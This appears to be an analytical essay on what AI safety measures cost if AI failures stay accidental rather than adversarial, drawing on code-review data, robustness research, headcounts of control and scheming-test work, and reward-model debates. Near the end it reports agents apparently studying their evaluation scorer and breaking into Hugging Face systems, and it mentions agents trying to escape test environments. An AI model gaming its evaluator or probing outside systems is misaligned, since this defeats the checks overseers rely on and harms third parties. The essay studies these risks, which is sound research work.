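*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its code output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

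| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. For people to review the same share of pull requests as before without anyone doing more work, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had.

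The remaining reviews also took longer. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled requests may have been harder in ways that the comparison missed. He and colleagues think the true delay could be larger, since the company had begun to approve some changes automatically.

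Human review can cost as much as the AI that writes the code. One company spent about $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. About 15 minutes of review costs the same if the reviewer is paid $80 an hour.

The drop in human review caused no visible damage. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests that some of the earlier review was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers did it about as well. But the measures miss faults that take months to appear, and developers may have used AI mostly for safer changes. The company was also unusually well placed to adopt AI, with no limits on spending for the tools.

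Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, also expected the volume of code to outgrow thorough human oversight, and proposed automated review as one response. But if AI reviewers tend to overlook the mistakes that AI authors make, 84% coverage overstates the protection. Testing for this requires people to check some of the same changes.

### Sampling instead of full review

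If errors arise by chance, reviewing a random sample of actions can provide much of the benefit of reviewing them all. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a month, all reversible, and one kind of mistake affects one action in 1,000. Reviewing every action at $2 each costs $200,000. Reviewing 3,000 random actions costs $6,000, and if reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, they have a 91% chance of finding the mistake. The developer can then fix its cause or add a rule that blocks it.

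Like random testing, the method relies on mistakes that recur whether or not anyone is looking. An adversarial agent might misbehave only once, and a 3% sample would then miss it at least 97% of the time, so a developer has reason to review everything such an agent does that could cause serious harm. If failures stay statistical, that reason disappears, and dropping full review is one of the clearest savings.

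The sample still has to be random. If reviewers look only at the largest code changes, they may never see a mistake that occurs in small ones, even though the agent isn't hiding it. Developers also need to do enough reviews at the start to justify doing fewer later. By the same calculation as for tests without a failure, meeting Lijo's 0.85% threshold takes 352 error-free drafts for every new model, or 88 hours of checking at 15 minutes per draft.

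Reviewing a sample of actions afterward doesn't undo the errors it finds, so it can't replace approval for irreversible actions. If a wrong deletion would cost $100,000 and one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, the expected loss per deletion is $100. A $2 review before each deletion would save $80 of that if it caught 80% of the errors.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents built on its models took for outside customers, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Claude made the judgements and some of the actions may have been simulated. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would add about five minutes to a 200-action task, compared with an hour when 10% of actions need approval. A developer can reduce the number of approvals further by keeping backups, because deleting a file is reversible if a copy exists where the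 agent can't reach it.

### The pauses of 2026

Delay is the broadest restriction because it holds up a whole system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment in the summer of 2026. If preparing a trained model for release takes three months, as Leike estimated for GPT-3's successors, a two-week pause adds about 15% to that time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

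These delays are a poor guide to how much delay caution would cause under the benign premise. They followed incidents in which agents broke into or probed outside computer systems. In the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents seem to have been trying to find out how their evaluation was scored, which the premise rules out. After an accident like the one at Replit, a developer needs to change the agent's permissions, which doesn't require stopping training.

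## Counts of research effort and engineering time

Research effort is harder to measure than compute or delay because nobody records how many hours go into each method. Counts of papers, researchers and engineers are rough substitutes. By these counts, people seem to have spent a great deal of effort on adversarial inputs, but much less on the possibility that an AI system will be the adversary.

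### Papers per point of accuracy

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the list at more than 1,000 papers. In October 2024, Gleave put the total at 10,000. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a successor to the list.

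If an average paper takes one person six months, those entries represent about 6,800 person-years of work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025. At that size, the field would need more than 11 years to do as much work.

CIFAR-10 results give some idea of what this effort achieved. Ordinary networks classify almost no images correctly under the standard attack. In 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reported about 46% accuracy. By April 2026, the leading model on RobustBench had reached 73.7%, a gain of about 28 percentage points, or one point for every 490 papers on the list. The true gain may be slightly larger, because today's standard attacks are stronger than those of 2017.

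Progress has also slowed. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalls that accuracy under attack was rising roughly in a straight line until 2020, a trend that would have put it near 90% by the time he spoke. Accuracy levelled off instead. Bartoldson and colleagues added three points in 2024, mostly by using more compute and choosing better model sizes. The record has hardly moved since, although the list of papers grew by about 3,700 between Gleave's talk and the list's last update.

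People in Bartoldson and colleagues' study got only about 90% of the attacked images right, so the field has covered almost two-thirds of the distance from 46% to human performance on this benchmark. Carlini's conclusion that the field has made very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve therefore seems too harsh here. He himself suggests that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the model and can alter any pixel.

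Dividing accuracy by the number of papers also treats all papers as equal and assumes that they all aimed to improve results on CIFAR-10. Many of them propose attacks or study other kinds of data, and some propose defences that don't work. Carlini describes a paper from a leading security conference that tested its defence with an attack that made the classifier more accurate. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. A paper like that, which doesn't improve robustness, counts the same as the 2020 paper that introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that gave the whole field a way to compare defences.

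### Harder to solve and harder to check

Many defences for image classifiers have failed, even though these classifiers are unusually easy to test. An attacker can alter an image using gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network, so anyone who can train a model can also attack it. This surprised Carlini, because no such procedure finds the bugs in an ordinary compiled program. He says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doesn't think anyone can do that for a language model.

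One reason is that the goal is hard to write down. An image has a correct label, but no formula equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers often use a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help. If an attack fails to raise that probability, another wording might still get the model to give the information. Testing is also harder because it requires searching through discrete tokens.

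Carlini told Gleave that text might be easier to defend than images, because a prompt offers far fewer possibilities than an image with a million continuous values. But he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded. Javier Rando and colleagues were more pessimistic in a 2025 paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still listed adversarial robustness among the challenges researchers have not fully solved.

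If failures arise by chance, much of this difficulty goes away, because testing on random prompts is enough. Someone still has to judge the answers, but judging one answer is easier than writing a formula that covers all of them.

Carlini argues that worst-case testing is useful even to people who worry only about accidents, because if someone trying to make a model fail can't do it, randomness won't either. This holds when the attacker's search covers everything that could happen by chance, but failing the test is weak evidence that a model will fail by accident. A developer who required models to pass the worst-case test would have rejected the averaging classifier in the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, even though it was almost perfect under random disturbances.

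His practical advice to alignment researchers, however, is to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first, because if a problem does, "you're going to lose". If AI proxy failure stays statistical, more of their problems can be worked on without solving adversarial examples first.

### Headcount by agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field into about 70 research agendas and estimates how many full-time equivalents work on most of them. The estimates are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and the top of many ranges is five or ten times the bottom.

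The agendas can be sorted by asking whether the work would lose its main purpose if no AI system ever modelled its evaluator and aimed at the weak points. Eight agendas meet that test:

- control, which tries to get useful work out of AI systems that may be attempting sabotage
- monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming
- lie and deception detectors
- tests for deception
- tests for scheming
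- tests for hidden messages
- tests for deliberate underperformance
- tests for whether a model knows that it is being tested

The case for nine agendas doesn't depend on AI being adversarial. Four mainly concern human misuse: filters and other safeguards, defences against poisoned training data, protections for models with public weights, and tests for knowledge about weapons. The other five are data filtering, data quality, synthetic data, mild optimization and the safety of reinforcement learning. The remaining 46 address both adversarial and non-adversarial failures or are hard to place. They include most interpretability research, which studies the inside of a network and could uncover an unintended error as well as a hidden plan.

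| Would the work need an adversarial AI? | Agendas | Sum of estimates (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 126–470 |
| No | 9 | 235–640 |
| Serves both, or unclear | 46 | 781–1,762 |

The sums count an estimate of "100+" as 100. They exclude iterative alignment, the ordinary work of improving a model by adjusting its outputs, which Arb Research estimates involves more than 500 people "in some sense". That work assumes that deception is hard for models, so it would belong in the second row and at least double that row's low end.

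On these figures, the agendas that need an adversarial AI account for 11% of the low total and 16% of the high total. Both totals are too high because the review can count the same person under several agendas. Even the low total, about 1,140 people, is nearly twice the separate estimate of 600 for the whole field. Applying the percentages to 600 gives roughly 65 to 100 people working on agendas that need an adversarial AI.

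The result depends on the sorting rule. Arb Research also labels agendas by the case they are meant for, and defines the "worst case" as a world in which power-seeking and deception by AI are common. Sorting by that label would raise the share to at least a fifth, mainly by adding the 100 to 200 people who reverse engineer networks. But the label excludes tests for scheming, and Arb Research classes the monitoring of written reasoning as work for the average case. Moving the monitoring agenda alone to the "both" row would lower the upper end of the first row from 470 to 370.

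Five of the eight agendas in the first row test whether models deceive, scheme or behave differently when watched. They account for 101 to 270 of the full-time equivalents. If the benign premise is true, these tests will find nothing that matters, but without them nobody would have much reason to believe it. The remaining 25 to 200 full-time equivalents work on control, monitoring and lie detectors, and a developer confident in the premise could cut those positions most easily.

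Headcounts for the four robustness methods are similarly modest, although none of the agendas matches a method exactly.

| Method | Nearest agendas | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Safeguards, red-teaming (attacking models to find faults) | 200 or more |
| Worst-case guarantees | Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 |
| Conservative reward penalties | Mild optimization, safety of reinforcement learning | 30–120 |
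| Restricted autonomy | Control | 5–50 |

The method with the largest headcount also has the clearest use against human attackers. Control would lose most of its purpose if proxy failure stays statistical, but it has the smallest headcount. That count excludes most of the engineers who build sandboxes and permission systems for commercial agents, because the review leaves out misuse and most security products.

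Funding is harder to trace. *Methodology*, the review's methods page, says that the reviewers don't collate public funding figures. They do list a call for proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that offered $40 million across 21 research areas. That averages $1.9 million per area, but the average doesn't show how much went to work on adversarial AI.

A reader found that the first version of the review gave invented titles, apparently written by a language model, to three papers listed for one organization. The links led to real work, and the reviewers corrected the titles. The mistake doesn't directly affect the headcounts, but it is another reason to treat them as guesses.

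### Engineers inside companies

Companies don't publish comparable numbers for their own staff. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and websites and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figure too low but didn't offer another. Anthropic objected that it builds safety work into all its key teams, so counting people with safety roles would miss much of it.

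The counts depend more on the definition used than on the counting method. Glass.ai's count of 373 is well below Arb Research's figure of more than 500 for iterative alignment alone, even though Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people with generic job titles. Arb Research's figure includes the teams that turn pretrained models into products. Neither source separates work on adversarial AI from other work.

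Leike's estimate for InstructGPT has the same limitation. His rough guess of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost covers an ordinary human feedback pipeline, which a developer would still need if proxy failure stayed statistical, so it is a poor estimate of what the developer would save. The percentage is also out of date. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he says that most of the cost didn't depend on the size of the model, and that aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort. If that model had cost ten times as much to develop, the same work would have been 0.5–2% of the total. He expected companies to spend more on larger models anyway, because a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

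In August 2026, Anthropic said that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. That is more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company, and probably more than the number of researchers in the whole field whose work depends on AI being adversarial. If they stay for a year, the engineers will put in more than seven times the 20 person-years that went into the seL4 proof.

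Most of that transfer would still be needed if AI proxy failure stayed statistical. Customers need a reliable service and private data whether or not models have aims of their own, and human attackers are reason enough to improve security. Some of the work may also go toward containing AI agents that try to escape their test environments, but that share can't be worked out from the total of 150.

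### What the same people would have done

Using a researcher's time means giving up the other work they would have done, and nobody observes the value of that work. One simple alternative use of that time is collecting human judgements. If 65 to 100 people each worked 2,000 hours a year and compared two answers every minute, they would produce 8 to 12 million comparisons a year. In the simple model of Aouad and colleagues, with 1% of answers relevant to a given prompt, going from 300,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the limit on quality from about 4.2 to 4.9 standard deviations. That would be a real gain, but a company could buy the same comparisons without using researchers.

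A better comparison would be with research that these people are suited to, but the value of that research is much harder to estimate. Someone who enjoys breaking security systems may be less productive when designing reward models, in which case the headcount overstates what moving them would save. Gleave points out that more compute could also replace some of the work, since larger models and more data solved other problems that had resisted a decade of research.

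Research on one threat can produce tools for another. Between 50 and 100 people work on monitoring concepts inside a network, which Arb Research describes as a way to detect deception. Under this agenda, Arb lists a paper by Cunningham and colleagues on classifiers that are cheaper to run. Anthropic later switched to probes of this kind for the first stage of its two-stage misuse filter, which cut the filter's compute about eightfold. A developer that had dropped the agenda because models weren't deceptive would have saved some salaries but paid more to run every conversation.

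## What researchers argue, and whether the benign premise holds

Robustness research is useful only if something searches for an evaluator's weak points. Researchers disagree about whether this search requires an adversary or ordinary training is enough. If ordinary training is enough, a developer who trusts the benign premise can cut less of this research than the premise seems to allow.

### Helpers that training can exploit

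FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that ordinary training is enough to lead an AI system to exploit flaws in the systems that train or check it. Most plans for aligning an AI system use a second system of this kind, which FAR.AI calls a helper. Examples include a reward model and a tool that inspects a network for signs of deception. If the helper has weak points, the main system can get a good result by exploiting them instead of doing its task.

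The main system can exploit its helper without intending to. Training a system to score higher on a reward model will push it towards whatever the reward model overrates, so the "adversary" may just be gradient descent. FAR.AI's researchers rated five kinds of plan by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

| Plan | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
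| Oversight with AI assistance, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, extended by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, and the benign premise lowers some of them more than others. In the first two rows, the incentive is the training signal, which exists whether or not the system has aims. An auditing tool gives no training signal, so only a system that knew about the audit and had long-term aims would have much reason to fool it. The premise therefore removes most of that risk. A little remains, because developers who keep adjusting the training until a model passes its audit are selecting for models that pass.

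Much of FAR.AI's evidence that capable systems stay exploitable comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. The adversary used less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 97% of its games against it. An adversary that started from random play was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a hardened version. More search helped KataGo only partly. It is strongly superhuman when it examines about 2,000 positions per move, but it still lost 76% of games when it examined 10 million.

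These results show that the search needs little intelligence. They are less informative about how often training will exploit a helper by accident, because the researchers rewarded the adversary only for beating KataGo and let it play as many games as it needed. By contrast, a developer who trains a language model against a reward model can limit how far the language model drifts and stop training early.

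More recently, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues tested leading reward models in *reWordBench*. They altered the inputs in ways that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking of the answers, and the models' performance dropped substantially. Rewording often happens without an attacker, so reward models seem fragile even to changes nobody has optimized.

### The robustness tax and FAR.AI's odds

FAR.AI also argued that robustness comes at the expense of capability, and called the loss a "robustness tax". DensePure, the leading method for certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2022, got 84% of unaltered images right, a level ordinary networks had reached four years earlier. The best accuracy had risen to 91% by then, so the four-year lag amounted to seven percentage points. Another defence, DiffPure, lowered accuracy on unaltered celebrity photographs from 99.43% to 94%, which means about ten times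 as many mistakes.

If robust systems always lag behind in capability, the most capable systems at any time will probably be vulnerable. FAR.AI therefore preferred "fault-tolerant alignment", methods that still work when a helper has weak points. Its researchers compared this to limiting a program's privileges instead of trying to remove every bug. They suggested keeping the main system away from its auditing tools, using several different kinds of helpers, and starting with imitation of people and then adding a controlled amount of optimization. These suggestions mostly suit the benign premise too, because different kinds of helpers share fewer chance errors and limited optimization reaches fewer of them.

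They also gave subjective odds on when researchers will solve adversarial robustness relative to the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did).

| Researchers solve adversarial robustness | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

"Solve" here means only that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It allows for smaller losses, such as when an attacker can always trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade. The 45% rests partly on the hope that AI will make the research cheaper and that valuable but vulnerable systems will attract far more money. Their precedent is cryptography, where the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, is still secure in practice.

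On these odds, there is an 80% chance that robustness research won't reach its goal by the time FAR.AI most wanted it. The odds are guesses from March 2023, and partial progress could still be useful. But they matter to a developer who believes the benign premise, because if weak helpers only waste effort in the meantime, the developer can wait until robustness is easier to achieve.

### A larger bill for labels

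Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that in ordinary training on human feedback, a weak reward model causes little besides wasted effort. When training finds an answer that the reward model overrates, human raters soon see it and mark it down, and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model may still overrate countless other answers, but it only has to be accurate about the answers the current model tends to give. Each batch of ratings lets the developer optimize a little further.

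In this account, a less robust reward model needs fresh labels more often, which raises labelling costs. Greenblatt added that larger models seem to learn more from each label, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep improving this. A reward model that trains the system badly would make the product worse, and developers would notice early because even weak systems can exploit a flawed reward model.

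Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, accepted much of this. He thought the worst outcome of the simple loop Greenblatt described was a model that moves from one flaw to the next and never becomes useful, which probably isn't dangerous. He objected that the number of labels needed might grow exponentially instead of linearly.

Suppose a reward model overrates 20 stylistic tricks, alone or in any combination. If marking down one trick lowers the score of every answer that contains it, 20 labels are enough. If raters have to mark down every combination separately, they need about a million labels, which takes 4.4 working years at two labels a minute. With 30 tricks, the first case still needs only 30 labels, but the second needs about a billion, or about 4,500 working years. Gleave pointed out that if the number of labels grows exponentially like this, a developer might as well drop the reward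 model and have people reward the system directly.

Neither Gleave nor Greenblatt offered a measurement. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived partly supports Gleave, because it implies that each additional nat of drift requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. But it doesn't cover labels collected in repeated rounds, as in Greenblatt's loop, and the experiments with such rounds don't establish the growth rate either.

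Greenblatt also mentioned direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in implicit form, and later experiments on overoptimization in such methods confirmed his suspicion.

### Measuring the tax by rolling back

Gleave proposed a way to measure the robustness tax. The developer trains a model against the current reward model for one stage and collects human judgements of the result. The developer then returns the model to its state before that stage, updates the reward model, and trains again. The developer can do this once per stage or repeat it until the raters approve. The final model has never learned from a reward that people rejected. Gleave expected the procedure to take many more labels than ordinary training, and suggested that the slowdown would indicate how severe the tax is.

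If training has ten stages and raters reject two attempts at each before approving a third, the developer runs 30 stages instead of ten. This adds 200% to the compute for this part of training. If this part normally accounts for a tenth of all training compute, the total rises by 20%. The developer also needs labels for the rejected attempts.

Greenblatt asked what rolling back would achieve besides changing the cost of labelling. Gleave answered that a mistaken reward might strengthen some part of the model that works against people's interests, and that later corrections might teach this part to hide instead of removing it. The benign premise excludes that outcome. But models in Wolf and colleagues' experiments often failed to recover from early overoptimization, which is a more ordinary reason to roll back.

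### What divides Greenblatt and Gleave

Greenblatt and Gleave agree about most of the mechanism but differ over how well its parts will work. Greenblatt expects corrections to generalize to similar answers and developers to keep collecting fresh labels. Gleave notes that collecting labels during training is a nuisance and that developers do as little of it as they can. He also expects the need for fresh labels to grow, because human feedback has so far mostly brought out skills that a model already had from pretraining, and teaching it to surpass every human at a task could take far more training against the reward model.

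Both also rely on people being able to recognize a bad answer. Greenblatt says his argument needs human raters whom the AI system can't fool. If a task is too complex for people to judge, buying more of their labels won't correct the reward model. Gleave considered this the most interesting part of the disagreement. One solution might be for the evaluator to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a slower process, which is probably easier than judging them all correctly.

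Some evidence suggests that training teaches models to fool raters, but it is weaker than it once looked. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines a well-known experiment in which models answered questions about stories. The reward model received each question, two possible answers and an argument, but never the story, so it couldn't reward correctness and probably rewarded arguments that sounded plausible. The model being trained often lacked the relevant part of the story too. The post concludes that much of the misleading behaviour may have come from this unrealistic set-up.

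That is more reassuring about models than about evaluators, because an evaluator that lacks the information to check an answer will reward plausible nonsense even when no system is trying to deceive it. Giving the evaluator the missing information would help more than adding labels or training against attacks.

Under the benign premise, Greenblatt's position is convincing only for tasks that people can judge, such as everyday writing and short programs.

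### Strong search without an enemy

Researchers also dispute whether an AI system's safety has to withstand adversarial pressure at all. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks it doesn't have to withstand every possible input. He argues that people's values can't do so either, and that people manage because they don't seek out experiences that would corrupt their judgement. He imagines a genie that writes a 30,000-word book perfectly optimized to convince the reader that it solves AI alignment. Few people would expect such a book to contain a real solution. Similarly, Pope argues that many inputs make ChatGPT misbehave, but it doesn't steer conversations towards them, so people who aren't trying to break it are mostly unaffected.

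The opposing view is that a planning system does search for errors in its proxy. An agent might have one network that predicts the consequences of its actions and another that estimates how good those consequences are. It compares thousands of plans and carries out the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high, and the search favours those plans for the same reason that best-of-N favours answers that the proxy overrates by chance. Similarly, players of a tabletop game with no ill will toward the person who wrote the rules can still ruin a carefully planned battle by finding that the rules let them make a bomb from bread and garlic.

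A defender of Pope's view can answer that the planner is part of the agent, and that an agent which knows its estimates are fallible can plan more cautiously. People do this when they distrust an offer that looks too good. This caution works only if the agent has some idea of where its estimates go wrong, and skill at planning doesn't automatically provide that. A conservative reward penalty is one way to provide it.

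Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "robust". In the weaker sense, a proxy is robust if selecting strongly for a high score still brings a comparable gain in quality. In the stronger sense, it has to hold up against someone who wants a high score and low quality. This difference can disappear when score and quality compete for a limited resource. Suppose an answer has room for 500 words, and the proxy gives 1 point for each informative word and 1.1 points for each word that merely sounds confident. An optimizer that maximizes only the score will fill all 500 words with confident filler, as would an enemy trying to lower quality.

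This defence of worst-case methods is consistent with the benign premise, because the optimizer in the example doesn't need to know who set the points or why. But it justifies protection only against what the search can reach. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, best-of-100 sampling shifted the average less than half as far as an attacker did. Gleave likewise accepts that a reward model only has to be robust around the model's current behaviour, although in 2023 he thought reward models fell short of even that. A developer who controls the strength of the search can therefore choose how much robustness to build in, which isn't possible against an attacker.

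The benign premise may or may not hold for a planning agent. If the agent searches for high estimates without representing where they come from, its failures are statistical. If it also models the grading script or the person who reads its reports, it can find plans that work by influencing them, and the same search becomes adversarial.

### Accidents or aims

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI failures look more like accidents or like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

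error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

On a coding benchmark, the researchers recorded which software tests each program passed. If a model's programs pass a given test with probability p, then bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). The total is 1 − p, so the error-incoherence for that test is p. A model that fails each test 10% of the time scores 0.9. One that always passes 90% of the tests and always fails the rest has the same average error but scores 0.

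The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more incoherent in attempts with more reasoning than usual, although accuracy was about the same.

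Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and those results were very noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

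Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What the measure misses

Critics of the paper object that variance has little to do with whether a system has a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 is extremely accurate, yet its error-incoherence is 99.9%, while a broken model that always gives the same answer can score 0. A good poker player bluffs at random, which the measure would count as incoherence. A system that hid its aims could also look harmless and erratic during testing. Critics also argue that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly reach more of the available answers than a short one, in which case the main result might reflect the questions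 more than the models.

The paper's defenders reasonably reply that a competent system with a stable wrong goal should fail consistently, so scattered failures are some evidence against such a goal. The evidence is weak here because an exam question gives a model little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. The models also date from the summer of 2025.

For the benign premise, the larger difficulty is that bias and variance don't correspond to adversarial and statistical failure.

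| | Same failure each time | Different failure each time |
|---|---|---|
| System doesn't model the evaluator | Answers are always too long | Random slips in a long calculation |
| System models the evaluator | The same cheat on every test | A new cheat on each run |

Overoptimization usually belongs in the top left cell because it is a systematic error that no system aims at. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious flaws in how they defined success, so their experiments provide little evidence about how proxies fail. But they worry that where the training objective is poorly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their conclusion that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more research supports spending on better proxies.

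The results are more useful for choosing safeguards. Averaging E attempts at the science questions cut the variance by a factor of about E and left the bias unchanged. If a system gives a wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, a majority vote of three attempts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting this way triples the compute and doesn't help when the system makes the same mistake on every attempt. It is also often impractical for agents because they can't undo their actions and start again.

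### Agents that studied their scorer

The most direct evidence against the premise comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that OpenAI's agents seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. The three investigators, including Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

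A system that studies its evaluator in order to score better is failing adversarially, so AI proxy failure doesn't always stay statistical. The incident can't show how common such failures are, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test that awards points for breaking into software. An assistant that drafts letters has far less reason or opportunity to do anything similar.

It is also unclear what caused the behaviour. METR wants independent investigators to establish, among other things, whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If they did, a statistical failure came first, because training would have rewarded attempts that happened to exploit a faulty scorer, and the models would have learned from this to look for faults. That would count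 against Greenblatt's view that exploiting an evaluator during training is mostly harmless. It would also mean that repairing scorers early protects against both kinds of failure. If the behaviour arose in some other way, repairs would help less, and developers would need isolation and review more.

The benign premise can still hold for particular systems. A best-of-N sampler can't represent its reward model, and an image classifier can't act on anything. FAR.AI's questions about ability and incentive are a reasonable test for other systems. An agent has both the ability and the incentive if it can run commands for hours, read its own grading code and earn reward for passing.
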